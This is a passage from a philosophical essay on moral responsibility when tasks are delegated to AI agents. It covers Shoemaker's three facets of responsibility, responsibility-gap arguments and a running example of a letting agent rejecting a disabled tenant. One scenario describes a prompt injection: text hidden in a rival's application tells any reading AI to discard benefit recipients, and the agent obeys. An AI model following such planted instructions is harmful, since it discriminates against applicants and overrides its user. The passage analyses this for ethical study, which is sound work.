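# Which facets of moral responsibility survive delegation to AI agents

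## Three facets of moral responsibility

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and something they did that makes it appropriate to praise or blame them for it. People and organisations now delegate tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through several steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. When an agent does harm, the person or organisation that delegated the task may not be the one that built the agent or put it into service, and none of them may have chosen the step that caused the harm. The delegator might still be responsible, or the delegation might make someone else responsible instead. There might also be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where responsibility for the harm seems due but no one meets the conditions for it. Whom people blame is a separate question, because they can blame the wrong person.

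"Responsible" can mean several things, and delegation need not affect them all in the same way. Suppose Nadia promises to drive her friend Tom to a hospital appointment on Tuesday morning, but goes to a long breakfast with a colleague instead, and Tom misses the appointment. Tom may conclude that Nadia is unreliable. That is a judgment of her character, and he can keep it to himself; perhaps he just calls someone else next time. He may also want to know her reasons for going to breakfast and whether they were any good. And he may resent her, which means that he is angry at being slighted and wants her to acknowledge what she did to him. He would not be seeking that acknowledgement if he were only judging her character or asking for her reasons.

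These responses usually occur together, but small changes to the story can separate them. If Nadia has kept every promise for ten years, Tom learns little about her character from one missed breakfast, but he can still be furious. If she stayed away because a neighbour had collapsed, he can ask for her reasons, accept them and stop being angry.

Philosophers have a name for what each response presupposes. An act is *attributable* to a person when it is their own in a way that makes it a basis for judging them morally. A person is *answerable* for an act when it makes sense to ask them to justify it and explain why they did it rather than something else. A person is *accountable* when it is fitting to blame, resent or sanction them for the regard they showed others.

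### From two faces to three

The modern discussion starts with P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Earlier philosophers had mostly asked what could justify punishment if prior causes determine everything people do. According to Shoemaker's *Responsibility* (2020), Strawson looked instead at ordinary emotions between people and at what makes them go away. For example, if someone steps on your foot, you resent it, but the resentment fades when you learn that a third person pushed him. You were reacting to the attitude you thought he had towards you, which Strawson's account calls his "quality of will".

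In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. He was replying to Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever flows from their "real self", roughly the values they endorse. A person with a traumatic childhood may have terrible values and act on them wholeheartedly. Wolf thought that tracing the bad act to the bad self was a superficial appraisal, and that real blame needs more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson denied that it was superficial, because an act that expresses someone's values shows where they stand, which matters to everyone who has to deal with them. This is attributability. But he agreed that holding people responsible also involves demanding certain conduct of them and treating them adversely when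 they fall short. This is accountability, and the adverse treatment raises a question of fairness that a description of character does not. Someone whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others may have a cruel character and still have a claim to gentler treatment. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005) likewise explains Watson's accountability as a matter of whether others can fairly apply sanctions.

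T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and Angela Smith, in a series of papers from 2005, instead ask whether an act or attitude reflects the person's own judgment about what there is reason to do. If it does, others can intelligibly demand a justification for it. *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs 2013) illustrates this with a destroyed couch. It makes sense to demand a justification from a person who destroys your couch. If your new puppy destroys it, you may be angry with the puppy, scold it and train it, but it makes no sense to demand that it justify itself.

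Smith also applies the test to beliefs, emotions, patterns of attention and many unintentional omissions, because these too generally reflect what a person takes to matter. Nadia would still be responsible if she had simply forgotten Tom. Scanlon and Smith take the test to settle who is open to blame, not merely to describe a person's character, and they reject the idea that a bad upbringing or a lack of voluntary control excuses by itself.

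In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, David Shoemaker (2011) argued that there are three conceptions of responsibility, and that Scanlon's theory conflates attributability with answerability and ignores the importance of accountability. *Responsibility From the Margins* (Shoemaker 2015) developed this criticism into a full theory. It starts from people's ambivalence about what he calls marginal agents, including people with depression, dementia, psychopathy or an intellectual disability, who seem responsible in some ways but not in others. Philosophers had interpreted Strawson's "quality of will" in three competing ways, as quality of character, of judgment or of regard for others. Shoemaker kept all three and assigned each its own kind of responsibility.

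| Facet | What others assess | What the person must be capable of | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Having cares and commitments of one's own | Admiration and disdain |
| Answerability | Judgment | Weighing reasons for an act against reasons for not doing it | Pride and regret |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Taking other people seriously, through empathy | Gratitude and anger |

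He uses emotions as evidence. Each emotion involves a feeling, an appraisal of its object and a tendency to act, and it fits when the appraisal is correct. We can therefore identify the kind of responsibility an emotion presupposes by working out what it appraises. Admiration involves appraising someone as excellent and a tendency to emulate them. The appraisal is of the person's "deep self", which is made up of emotional cares and considered commitments, so only a being with such a self can be a fitting object of admiration or disdain.

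A person who regrets a decision judges it to have been a poor one and is moved to decide differently in future. Regret involves considering the alternatives not chosen, which is why Shoemaker (2018), in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, ties answerability to "instead of" reasons. Asking Nadia why she went to breakfast means asking why she went *instead of not going*. Someone with no access to the considerations against an act may be able to state a motive for it, but cannot answer that question. Where Nadia might feel regret, onlookers feel disapproval or disappointment.

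An angry person sees someone as having slighted another, and tends to confront the offender to make them grasp what they did. The offender can grasp this only if they are capable of empathy, by which Shoemaker means both understanding another person's point of view and being able to feel something of what they feel.

### Cases in which the facets separate

If each facet depends on a different capacity, a person could have one facet without another. Shoemaker holds that none of the three is necessary for any of the others, and he offers the marginal cases as evidence.

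Psychopathy involves a profound lack of empathy. On Shoemaker's view, a psychopath's acts are attributable to him because he can be cruel and others can fittingly despise him for it. He is not accountable, because he cannot grasp what other people's anger at him is meant to convey. Shoemaker's position on answerability is less consistent. The 2018 summary lists psychopaths among those who can be answerable without being accountable. But Talbert (2016), in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, reads the book as holding that psychopaths are not open to disapproval of their judgment either, to the degree that they cannot see other people's interests as giving them reasons. The two positions can perhaps be reconciled, since a psychopath may judge well about his own affairs and badly about anything that depends on someone else's. In that case, answerability comes in degrees and varies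 with the subject matter.

Shoemaker argues that many adults with mild intellectual disabilities, by contrast, have characters of their own and are capable of empathy, but have an impaired capacity to weigh reasons. On this view, such a person is accountable but not answerable. It may be fitting to be hurt and angry, and to want her to feel what she has done, but unfitting to criticise her for poor moral judgment.

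Even ordinary people act on whims. Suppose Nadia, after her ten reliable years, goes to breakfast on an impulse that reflects nothing she stands for. The impulse still shows a lack of regard for Tom that morning. As Talbert reports the view, Tom's anger is fitting even though the act does not express Nadia's character. On this view, she is accountable for the act, but it is not attributable to her in Shoemaker's strict sense.

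Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, extended the approach to a nonhuman agent, BP. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed eleven workers and sent nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico over five months. Shoemaker was living in New Orleans, where everyone was angry at BP but could not find a target for that anger. People protested at BP petrol stations and boycotted them, but BP had sold those stations years earlier, so the people who suffered were independent small-business owners.

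Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can make decisions that no single member endorses, and can be criticised for its reasons. Michael McKenna replies that a company cannot understand resentment, so resenting it makes no sense. Shoemaker argues that the two sides look incompatible only to someone who thinks responsibility is one thing. The petrol stations are also a clear example of displaced blame, which is blame that falls on people who do not meet the conditions for it.

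How much of this holds depends heavily on whether blame is a kind of communication, which Talbert doubts. People are angry at the dead, who will never acknowledge anything, and at committed mafiosi or torturers, from whom they expect no acknowledgement. Shoemaker can reply that the mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy. But Talbert suspects that blame also includes a simpler anger, aroused just by the fact that another intelligent being has treated someone with unjustifiable cruelty. If he is right, psychopaths are open to more blame than Shoemaker allows, and the requirements for fitting blame are generally less demanding.

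### Smith's case for a single kind

A more radical objection to the three-way division comes from Smith (2012), who argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's 2011 paper, that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

To argue against attributability as a separate facet, Smith has to explain cases in which something seems to reflect on a person who could not answer for it. Shoemaker's best example is a mother who still cares for her son, a serial killer, while judging him worthless. He thinks her love reflects on her but that she has no reasons for it, so it is pointless to ask her to justify it. Smith doubts that she has no reasons. A woman who gave up the boy at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel this way; the love responds to a shared history, and mothers in this position can usually say what they see in their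 sons. Smith admits she knows of no way to settle who is right about such examples.

Hubbs, who sides with her, thinks the case is weaker than it looks even if the mother has nothing to say. He borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's point that the question "Why?" can be appropriate even when the honest reply is that there is no answer. A person with no justification for a racist aversion is in that position, and others hold the lack of an answer against him.

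Smith argues that Shoemaker's 2011 account of attributability includes too much. It counted a psychological feature as attributable to someone if it was central to their motivation and helped explain their attitudes. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and severe depression meet both conditions, yet most people do not think anyone responsible for having them. Smith also gives the example of someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, then takes the word back on hearing that Joe has severe OCD. If "coward" were purely a description of character, she argues, there would be no reason to withdraw it. People withdraw it because they no longer think Joe answerable.

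The observation about "coward" is good, but the argument from OCD is less decisive than it was in 2012, because the 2015 theory ties attributability to a person's cares and commitments, which merely compulsive behaviour does not express. Smith also concedes in a footnote that her own theory faces a version of the problem, since the fears of someone with OCD look like evaluative judgments, and she defers a full answer.

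Smith argues against treating accountability as a separate kind of responsibility, using a married couple Shoemaker invented, George and Martha. In one story, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them and has dropped hints for years, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker had said that George is merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith thinks he is responsible in the same way for both, but that the affairs are a far more serious offence. To show this, she changes the first story so that Martha finally blurts out, with obvious resentment, that she does not like carnations. George and his conduct are the same as before, so if he is now accountable, Martha's outburst must have made him so, which Smith argues cannot be right.

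Smith places disappointment, disdain, resentment and reproach on one continuum of responses, all of which require that the person be answerable. Which response is appropriate is a further question about the ethics of blame. It depends on how serious the failing was, how the two people are related and perhaps the blamer's own moral standing.

This argument works well against a definition of accountability based on what the blamer does, as the 2011 definition partly was, with its emphasis on sanction. The 2015 version is less vulnerable because it makes accountability depend on whether George can regard Martha at all, which is a fact about George. The remaining disagreement is over whether a failure of regard is always at bottom a failure of judgment about what matters. Smith would say that it is, but Shoemaker disagrees. His counterexample is the person with a mild intellectual disability,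 who can feel what she did to someone without being able to assess it.

This disagreement matters for any attempt to trace responsibility facet by facet. If Smith is right, nobody can be accountable for a harm without being answerable for it, and no harm can be attributable to someone who could not be asked to justify it. The only question would be whether the person's own judgments about reasons lie behind the harm. If so, they are open in principle to the whole range of responses, and otherwise to none. The three terms would still usefully name different responses to wrongs, since it matters to Tom whether he gets an explanation, an apology or neither, but they would no longer mark three separate ways for Nadia to escape responsibility. If Shoemaker is right, someone who delegates a task could lose one facet of responsibility and keep the others.

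### Causes, roles and liability

People also use "responsible" in senses other than those above. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the word's meanings with a taxonomy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, built around the formula "actor A is responsible for occurrence O".

Causal responsibility means only that A was a cause of O, not necessarily the most important one. Porter and colleagues use a test from tort law, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Storms and software can pass this test, and so can small children, whom nobody blames morally for it.

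Role responsibility concerns the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a safety engineer's responsibility for testing the brakes. It is forward-looking because it is about what someone ought to do. Porter and colleagues say an assignment should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. A duty to take over a self-driving car in an instant, for example, is not achievable.

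Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. It often depends on fault. Criminal liability normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, and negligence requires that the defendant caused the harm by breaching a duty of care. But the law also has strict liability for defective products, and vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. Neither requires the payer to have done anything morally wrong. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and its criminal and civil payments exceeded $42 billion, but Shoemaker treats this as a separate subject from whether anyone can fittingly resent BP.

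Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary for being morally responsible for it. Accountability further requires that the actor failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Neither condition is sufficient, so finding the cause of an accident, or the person whose job it was to prevent it, does not yet identify anyone to blame.

They use "attributability" differently from Shoemaker, to mean voluntary authorship of an occurrence, which they hold makes it reasonable to ask the author for reasons. This covers most of what Shoemaker calls answerability and drops his requirement that the act express character. They also say that nobody is accountable for something not attributable to them, which is mostly compatible with what Shoemaker says about whims. A whim is a voluntary act, so Nadia's breakfast is attributable to her in their sense, though not in his.

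### Control and knowledge

On nearly every account, a person is morally responsible for what happened only if they had enough control over the act (the control condition) and were sufficiently aware of what it involved (the knowledge condition). Porter and colleagues put these conditions in practical terms, requiring that the person could realistically have chosen not to be a cause of the harm, for instance because no one was coercing them, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

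Philosophers disagree about how much control responsibility requires. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones never wavers and acts for his own reasons, so he seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that responsibility requires only "guidance control", which a person has when the act comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. A hypnotised person lacks guidance control because they would have done the same whatever the reasons against it. Scanlon and Smith require even less control, since they consider people responsible for attitudes and lapses they never chose.

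The knowledge condition separates causing something from being to blame for it. Someone who flips a light switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused the explosion but is not to blame for it. People are answerable for an act under some descriptions but not others. In an example of Anscombe's that Hubbs retells, a man pumps water into a house, not knowing that somebody has poisoned the supply. He can say why he is moving the lever up and down, but he can properly reject the question of why he is poisoning the household, because he does not know that he is doing so.

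Both conditions apply to the results of acts as well as to the acts themselves. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio's principle is that someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided they meet the knowledge condition for that result. Nadia is responsible for the missed appointment in this derivative way because she chose the breakfast and could foresee its effect on Tom. Some philosophers reject the extension to results because luck plays so large a part in them. They hold that an assassin whose bullet hits a passing bird and one who kills the target are to blame only for what they willed, which is the same in both cases.

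A person can also fail a condition through their own doing. Someone too drunk to control or notice what they are doing meets neither condition when they cause harm, but most people still hold them responsible because they chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. It also applies to ignorance when a person neglected to find out what they should have, though philosophers disagree about what that neglect must involve. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that ignorance is culpable only if it traces back to something the person did while knowing it was wrong. This excuses many people, including anyone who never realised there was something to check. Under a looser standard, ignorance is culpable if the person could and should have known. The choice between these standards matters for delegation because people who hand over a task seldom know in detail how the other party will do it.

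## Delegation to people, to AI agents, and the argument for a responsibility gap

Delegating a task means handing it over with some discretion about how to do it. A letting agent asked to find a tenant has far more discretion than a neighbour asked to post a letter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into parts. A delegator also gives the delegate authority to act, and has to decide how detailed the objective should be, how freely the delegate may pursue it and how closely to monitor the work.

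Some accounts describe delegation as transferring responsibility and accountability along with authority. That is true of role responsibility, since a manager can make it someone's job to check references. But moral responsibility can't be transferred by assigning it, because it depends on what each person controlled, knew and cared about.

### Delegation and control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that people can delegate a task without giving up control of it. They distinguish control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity, and argue that people can hand over the activity while keeping the capacity. A security guard who watches the door of a bank all night while robbers break in from underneath is controlling but does not have control. A university department that installs automatic lights in its corridor stops flipping switches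 but still controls its lights. It may even control its energy use better, since the lights now go off when people are too lazy or forgetful to turn them off. Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020) concerns how people often introduce technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that machines are taking control away from them.

Whether a delegator keeps the capacity depends on the arrangements. For the lights, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think it is enough that the department made the decision and could reverse it at another meeting. But a political leader who approved the use of military drones and has no way to shut them down no longer controls them. She may still be responsible for what they do if she had some control over the earlier decision and could reasonably have foreseen where it would lead.

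A delegator may be able to reverse a policy but unable to prevent a particular result of it. If the lights fail while someone is walking down the corridor, next month's meeting comes too late to help that person. Much of the dispute about AI agents is over whether responsibility requires control over the general arrangement or over the particular case that goes wrong.

### Ana, Ben and the letting agent

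Ana is a landlord looking for a tenant. Ben applies for her flat. He can afford the rent and has paid his previous landlords on time for years, but he is turned down solely because he receives a disability benefit. This is unfair to him, and he has to keep sleeping at his sister's.

Suppose that Ana has delegated the choice to Carl, a human letting agent, and asked him only for a reliable tenant. Carl thinks people on benefits are trouble and turns Ben down without calling his references. Carl is responsible in three ways, even though he was working for Ana. The rejection is attributable to him because it came from his own view of people like Ben. He is answerable for it because Ben can sensibly ask why he gave so much weight to the benefit and none to the payment record. He is accountable for it because he showed no regard for Ben.

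Ana chose Carl and gave him his instructions, so Ben can still ask her why she picked him and whether she means to let the decision stand. How far he can fairly resent her depends on what she knew. If earlier applicants had complained about Carl and she ignored them, Ben has good reason to be angry with her. He has little reason if she had checked and found a spotless record. If she had told Carl to refuse anyone on benefits, the rejection would express her attitude at least as much as his, though Carl would still be responsible for going along with it. A delegate can therefore acquire responsibility without reducing the delegator's.

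Now replace Carl with an AI agent. A software company built it (the developer), a letting platform offers it to landlords (the deployer), and Ana gives it the task (the user). It can read applications, search the web, contact referees and send emails. Ben loses the flat in each of four versions:

- In the *rule version*, Ana writes an instruction to reject anyone who receives disability benefit, and the agent applies it.
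- In the *goal version*, Ana asks only for a tenant who will pay on time and stay for several years. The agent treats disability benefit as a sign of risk and rejects Ben, though nobody told it to.
- In the *list version*, the agent ranks twelve applicants, with a short reason for each, and puts Ben last because of his benefit. Ana approves the list without reading it, and the agent sends out the rejections.
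- In the *message version*, another applicant hides a line of text in his application telling any AI system that reads it to discard people who receive disability benefit. The agent follows it.

We can find out what the AI agent changes by comparing each version with one in which a human did the same thing on the same terms. Carl could also apply Ana's rule, interpret her goal, give her a shortlist that she signs unread, or act on a forged email. For each facet, we then ask who meets its conditions in the human case and who meets them in the AI case.

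A facet *persists* if the delegator still meets its conditions for the harm. It *migrates* if someone else meets them because of the delegation, as Carl does. It *vanishes* if no one meets them, though someone would have if a human had done the task. If a burst pipe destroys Ben's application, blame has not vanished in this sense, because nobody would have been to blame with Carl in charge either. A facet can both persist and migrate, as answerability does when Ana and Carl each owe Ben an explanation.

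To persist, a facet must also apply to the rejection itself. Ana might be accountable for choosing an agent carelessly but not for what happened to Ben. Sartorio's principle can connect the two, because it extends responsibility for an act to the results the person could foresee. But even where Ana's accountability persists, Carl's contempt has no obvious counterpart in the goal version, so Ben may have less to resent, and fewer people to resent for it, than in the version with Carl.

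### The argument for a gap

The argument that responsibility vanishes goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons. Between them they supply four premises:

- The *control premise*: people are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what it would do.
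- The *loss premise*: when a machine learns or chooses for itself, neither its makers nor its users have that control and knowledge.
- The *machine premise*: the machine is not responsible either.
- The *demand premise*: someone ought to be responsible for harms of this kind.

The control, loss and machine premises imply that nobody is responsible. The demand premise makes this a gap rather than an accident that people can accept as nobody's fault.

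Matthias supports the control premise with examples of ordinary machines. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is responsible because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes no one has enough control. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, people do not blame the technician, and society absorbs the cost.

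To support the loss premise, he imagines a Mars vehicle that learns by storing images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to plan its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decision was based on data the vehicle gathered on Mars.

Matthias thinks programmers have been losing control gradually. A programmer who writes every line of code can find and fix every error. The programmer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, may not know in what order it will apply them but can still read and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. A system that keeps learning by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve. Software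 agents also act where their makers cannot see them, so a fault may be discovered much later. The operator cannot always step in either, because some machines have information that the operator lacks, and others, such as the controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, act too fast.

He grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. This sets a very high standard for the knowledge that responsibility requires. Someone who drives with worn brakes cannot say which journey will end in a crash, but knows enough to be responsible when one does. If knowing the kind of risk is enough, the loss premise is false of many people who use learning machines.

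Matthias counts someone as responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked (roughly, answerability), or if they are rightly subject to reactions such as resentment and praise (roughly, accountability). He applies one control requirement to both without arguing that they need the same amount of control, so his argument could succeed for one and fail for the other.

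Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned; perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Sparrow argues that the programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. He compares blaming the programmers of a system that learns from experience to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

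An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow says the same would hold for the officer who sends out the robot if the robot were only unpredictable. But he thinks a truly autonomous weapon would choose its own targets, so its orders would influence what it does without determining it. This is a stronger condition than Matthias's, and Sparrow concedes that the weapons of 2007 did not meet it. Anyone applying his argument to Ana has to show that her agent did more than behave unpredictably. Otherwise she is responsible for what it did, just as the officer is responsible for the deaths the shells cause.

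Sparrow also holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. This is hard to accept in Carl's case, because he is as autonomous as anyone, yet Ana shares responsibility for Ben's rejection if she hired Carl knowing how he treats people on benefits. Sparrow could reply that Ana is responsible only for hiring Carl, but the rejection was a foreseeable result of hiring him, and derivative responsibility covers such results.

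Sparrow's comparison of robots to child soldiers has a similar problem. Children are autonomous enough that their commanders do not control them, but not enough to be responsible for what they do, and Sparrow expects the same to be true of robots. It is difficult to believe that a commander who arms a ten-year-old is less to blame for a killing because the child chose the victim.

Sparrow bases the machine premise on punishment. He holds that to be responsible is to be a suitable object of punishment, which requires being able to suffer in ways that would move us to sympathy, and to remorse if we had punished an innocent. He bases the demand premise on respect for the enemy, arguing that someone should accept responsibility for taking a life and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The relatives' entitlement is to answerability,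 and it would remain even if nobody deserved punishment.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must change its moral practices and laws, but Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be wrong.

### Which premise each reply denies

Some critics deny the control premise, at least if it requires control over the particular outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for the civilians it kills. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces harms back to the people who decided to delegate. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing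 accepts in advance. This could ensure that someone owes the victims' relatives an explanation. But volunteering may not make that person a fitting target of resentment, because resentment responds to how the person regarded the victims.

Others deny that the loss premise has to be true. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in design or use to understand what the system can and cannot do, to know that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it, and to be able to fulfil that role. These are standards for building systems, so they show how to avoid a gap but do not show that existing systems have avoided one.

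The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* rejects the machine premise, arguing that future military robots could be morally responsible and blameworthy. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, reject it in a weaker sense. They treat responsibility as a social role meant to encourage good behaviour, and hold that humans and AI systems can share it. But they add that the machine's share is not about blame and that ultimate responsibility stays with humans, so their view would not give Ben anyone new to resent.

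Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe as "deflationists", deny the demand premise. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. They argue that it can accept the same of AI if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care with AI is, and that leaving the threshold to engineers lets experts decide when experts are blameless. The requirement to minimise each person's risk still matters for Ben, because an agent that finds good tenants on average but regularly turns away disabled people would presumably fail it.

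A few replies address the idea of a gap itself. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility. Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the AI gap to older problems about many hands and collective agency. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) divides the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

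### Four gaps and three facets

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias identified only one of four gaps. The table sets out all four with the nearest facet.

| Gap | What AI makes harder | Example | Nearest facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blaming someone on the basis of intention, knowledge or control | An avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent | Accountability |
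| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis | Answerability |
| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to a public forum | A contractor that cannot or will not say why its welfare software failed | Answerability, with some accountability |
| Active responsibility | Recognising and fulfilling duties to prevent harm | A manager who thinks side effects on users are not her concern | None |

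The names are confusing, because what they call "moral accountability" is closest to answerability. The two still differ, since their gap concerns a person's *ability* to explain, whereas answerability concerns whether it makes sense to ask for a justification. It still makes sense to ask a doctor why she relied on the software, even if she cannot explain how it reached its diagnosis. If she has no good reply, that counts against her, much as having no justification for an aversion counts against the person in Hubbs's example. Likewise, in the goal version, Ana may still be answerable even if she has no idea why the agent distrusted people on disability benefit.

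Culpability only partly corresponds to accountability in Shoemaker's sense. It also covers legal punishment and compensation, and it depends on intention, knowledge and control rather than on how the person regarded others. Public accountability combines explanation with judgment and possible consequences. It applies to people with public functions, so it would cover a council letting a flat but not Ana.

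Active responsibility is a forward-looking kind of role responsibility. A failure in it can be the fault that makes someone culpable later. If Ana should have considered whether an AI agent might discriminate but never did, her lack of awareness is a gap in active responsibility. That lack of awareness may also be what makes her culpable, in which case there is no gap in culpability.

The four concern blame, explanation and duty. None corresponds to attributability, which is about whether a harm is someone's own act or expresses their character. Matthias comes closer to that question when he writes that we must attribute a learning machine's errors to the machine itself.

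### What current AI agents change

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about lifts, robots and weapons. Several features of today's AI agents affect the loss premise, and some strengthen it while others weaken it.

Users can state goals in plain language, which weakens the premise when the instruction is specific, because anyone can read what Ana asked for in the rule version. The premise is stronger when the goal is vague and the agent has to work out its own criteria. Carl might have asked Ana what she meant by "reliable", or refused to apply an unfair rule. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety filter, and want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a human to check them. When an agent simply complies, the task no longer passes through a person who could have objected and would have been responsible for not objecting.

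Agents also work through many steps, which makes any single step harder to foresee. If one agent passes part of the task to another, Tomašev and colleagues expect small misunderstandings of the original intention to spread down the chain. An agent can be unpredictable even if it doesn't learn as it works, because its next step depends on what it has just read. Still, Ana may be able to foresee what kind of mistake an agent could make, even if she can't foresee at which step.

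Tools let an agent act on a bad judgment. A draft rejection harms nobody, but the agent can't take back one that Ben has read. Tools that bring in outside material expose the agent to messages like the one hidden in the rival's application. But tools also give people a way to control the agent, because Ana or the platform can withhold permission to send rejections. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on irreversible steps.

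Speed supports the loss premise in air combat, but much less in letting a flat, where Ana could have waited a day and read the list. Matthias counts supervision as impossible when it is impossible "in principle or for economic reasons", but someone who could have checked and found it too expensive did have control. Approval may be worth little, though. Sparrow pointed out that the problem returns when a human has the last word but depends on information from a machine about the situation, like a pilot whose display marks aircraft as friend or foe.

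The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a case of such dependence. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which had an automated defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian, but their captains did not challenge the Vincennes because they assumed its system gave the crew better information.

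Agents can keep logs of the pages they opened, the tools they used and the messages they sent. Matthias worried about machines acting out of their makers' sight, and a log lets someone reconstruct what happened. Logs help with answerability more than with control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a system may be open to scrutiny only afterwards and only by a select few, and a list of steps may not reveal why the agent took them.

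A record also doesn't help if people ignore it. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one operator had become so used to its cryptic error messages that she did not notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. But once a log that Ana can read shows that the agent rejected Ben because of his benefit, she cannot tell the next disabled applicant that she had no way of knowing.

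## Attributability: whose act is it?

Suppose Ben finds out why he lost the flat and asks whose act it was. In the goal version, Ana can truthfully reply that she never told the agent to count a disability benefit against anyone. Whether the rejection is still attributable to her depends partly on what "attributable" means, and writers on AI use the word in two ways.

In Scanlon's sense, an act is attributable to someone if it can be a basis for appraising them morally at all, whether favorably or unfavorably. Breaking a window to rescue a child from a fire is attributable to the rescuer, even though they had an excellent reason. Porter uses the word in this broad sense and notes that it includes what Shoemaker calls answerability. For Watson and Shoemaker, an attributable act must express something about the person, such as their values or commitments.

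When people act for themselves, the two usually go together, except in cases such as whims. Delegation easily separates them. If Ana has nothing against people on benefits, the rejection doesn't express her character. But she set up the arrangement that produced it, so Ben may reasonably think she has something to justify.

An act can match someone's character without being attributable to them. Suppose Ana does despise people on benefits, but she gave the agent the same neutral goal, and it came to count Ben's benefit against him without any influence from her. The rejection is what she would have wanted, but her contempt played no part in it. If the agent had instead read her old emails about applicants and copied the pattern, her contempt would have produced the rejection, even though she never put it into an instruction.

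### Tracing a harm to the decision to delegate

Porter is concerned with harms that nobody foresaw or was negligent in failing to foresee. In one of her cases, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car. Trees cast striped shadows across the road, and the sensors are slow to detect a small child who runs out from behind parked cars. The car signals Jacinta to take over but leaves her too few seconds, and it hits the child. In another case, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull so hard that it wrenches his shoulders.

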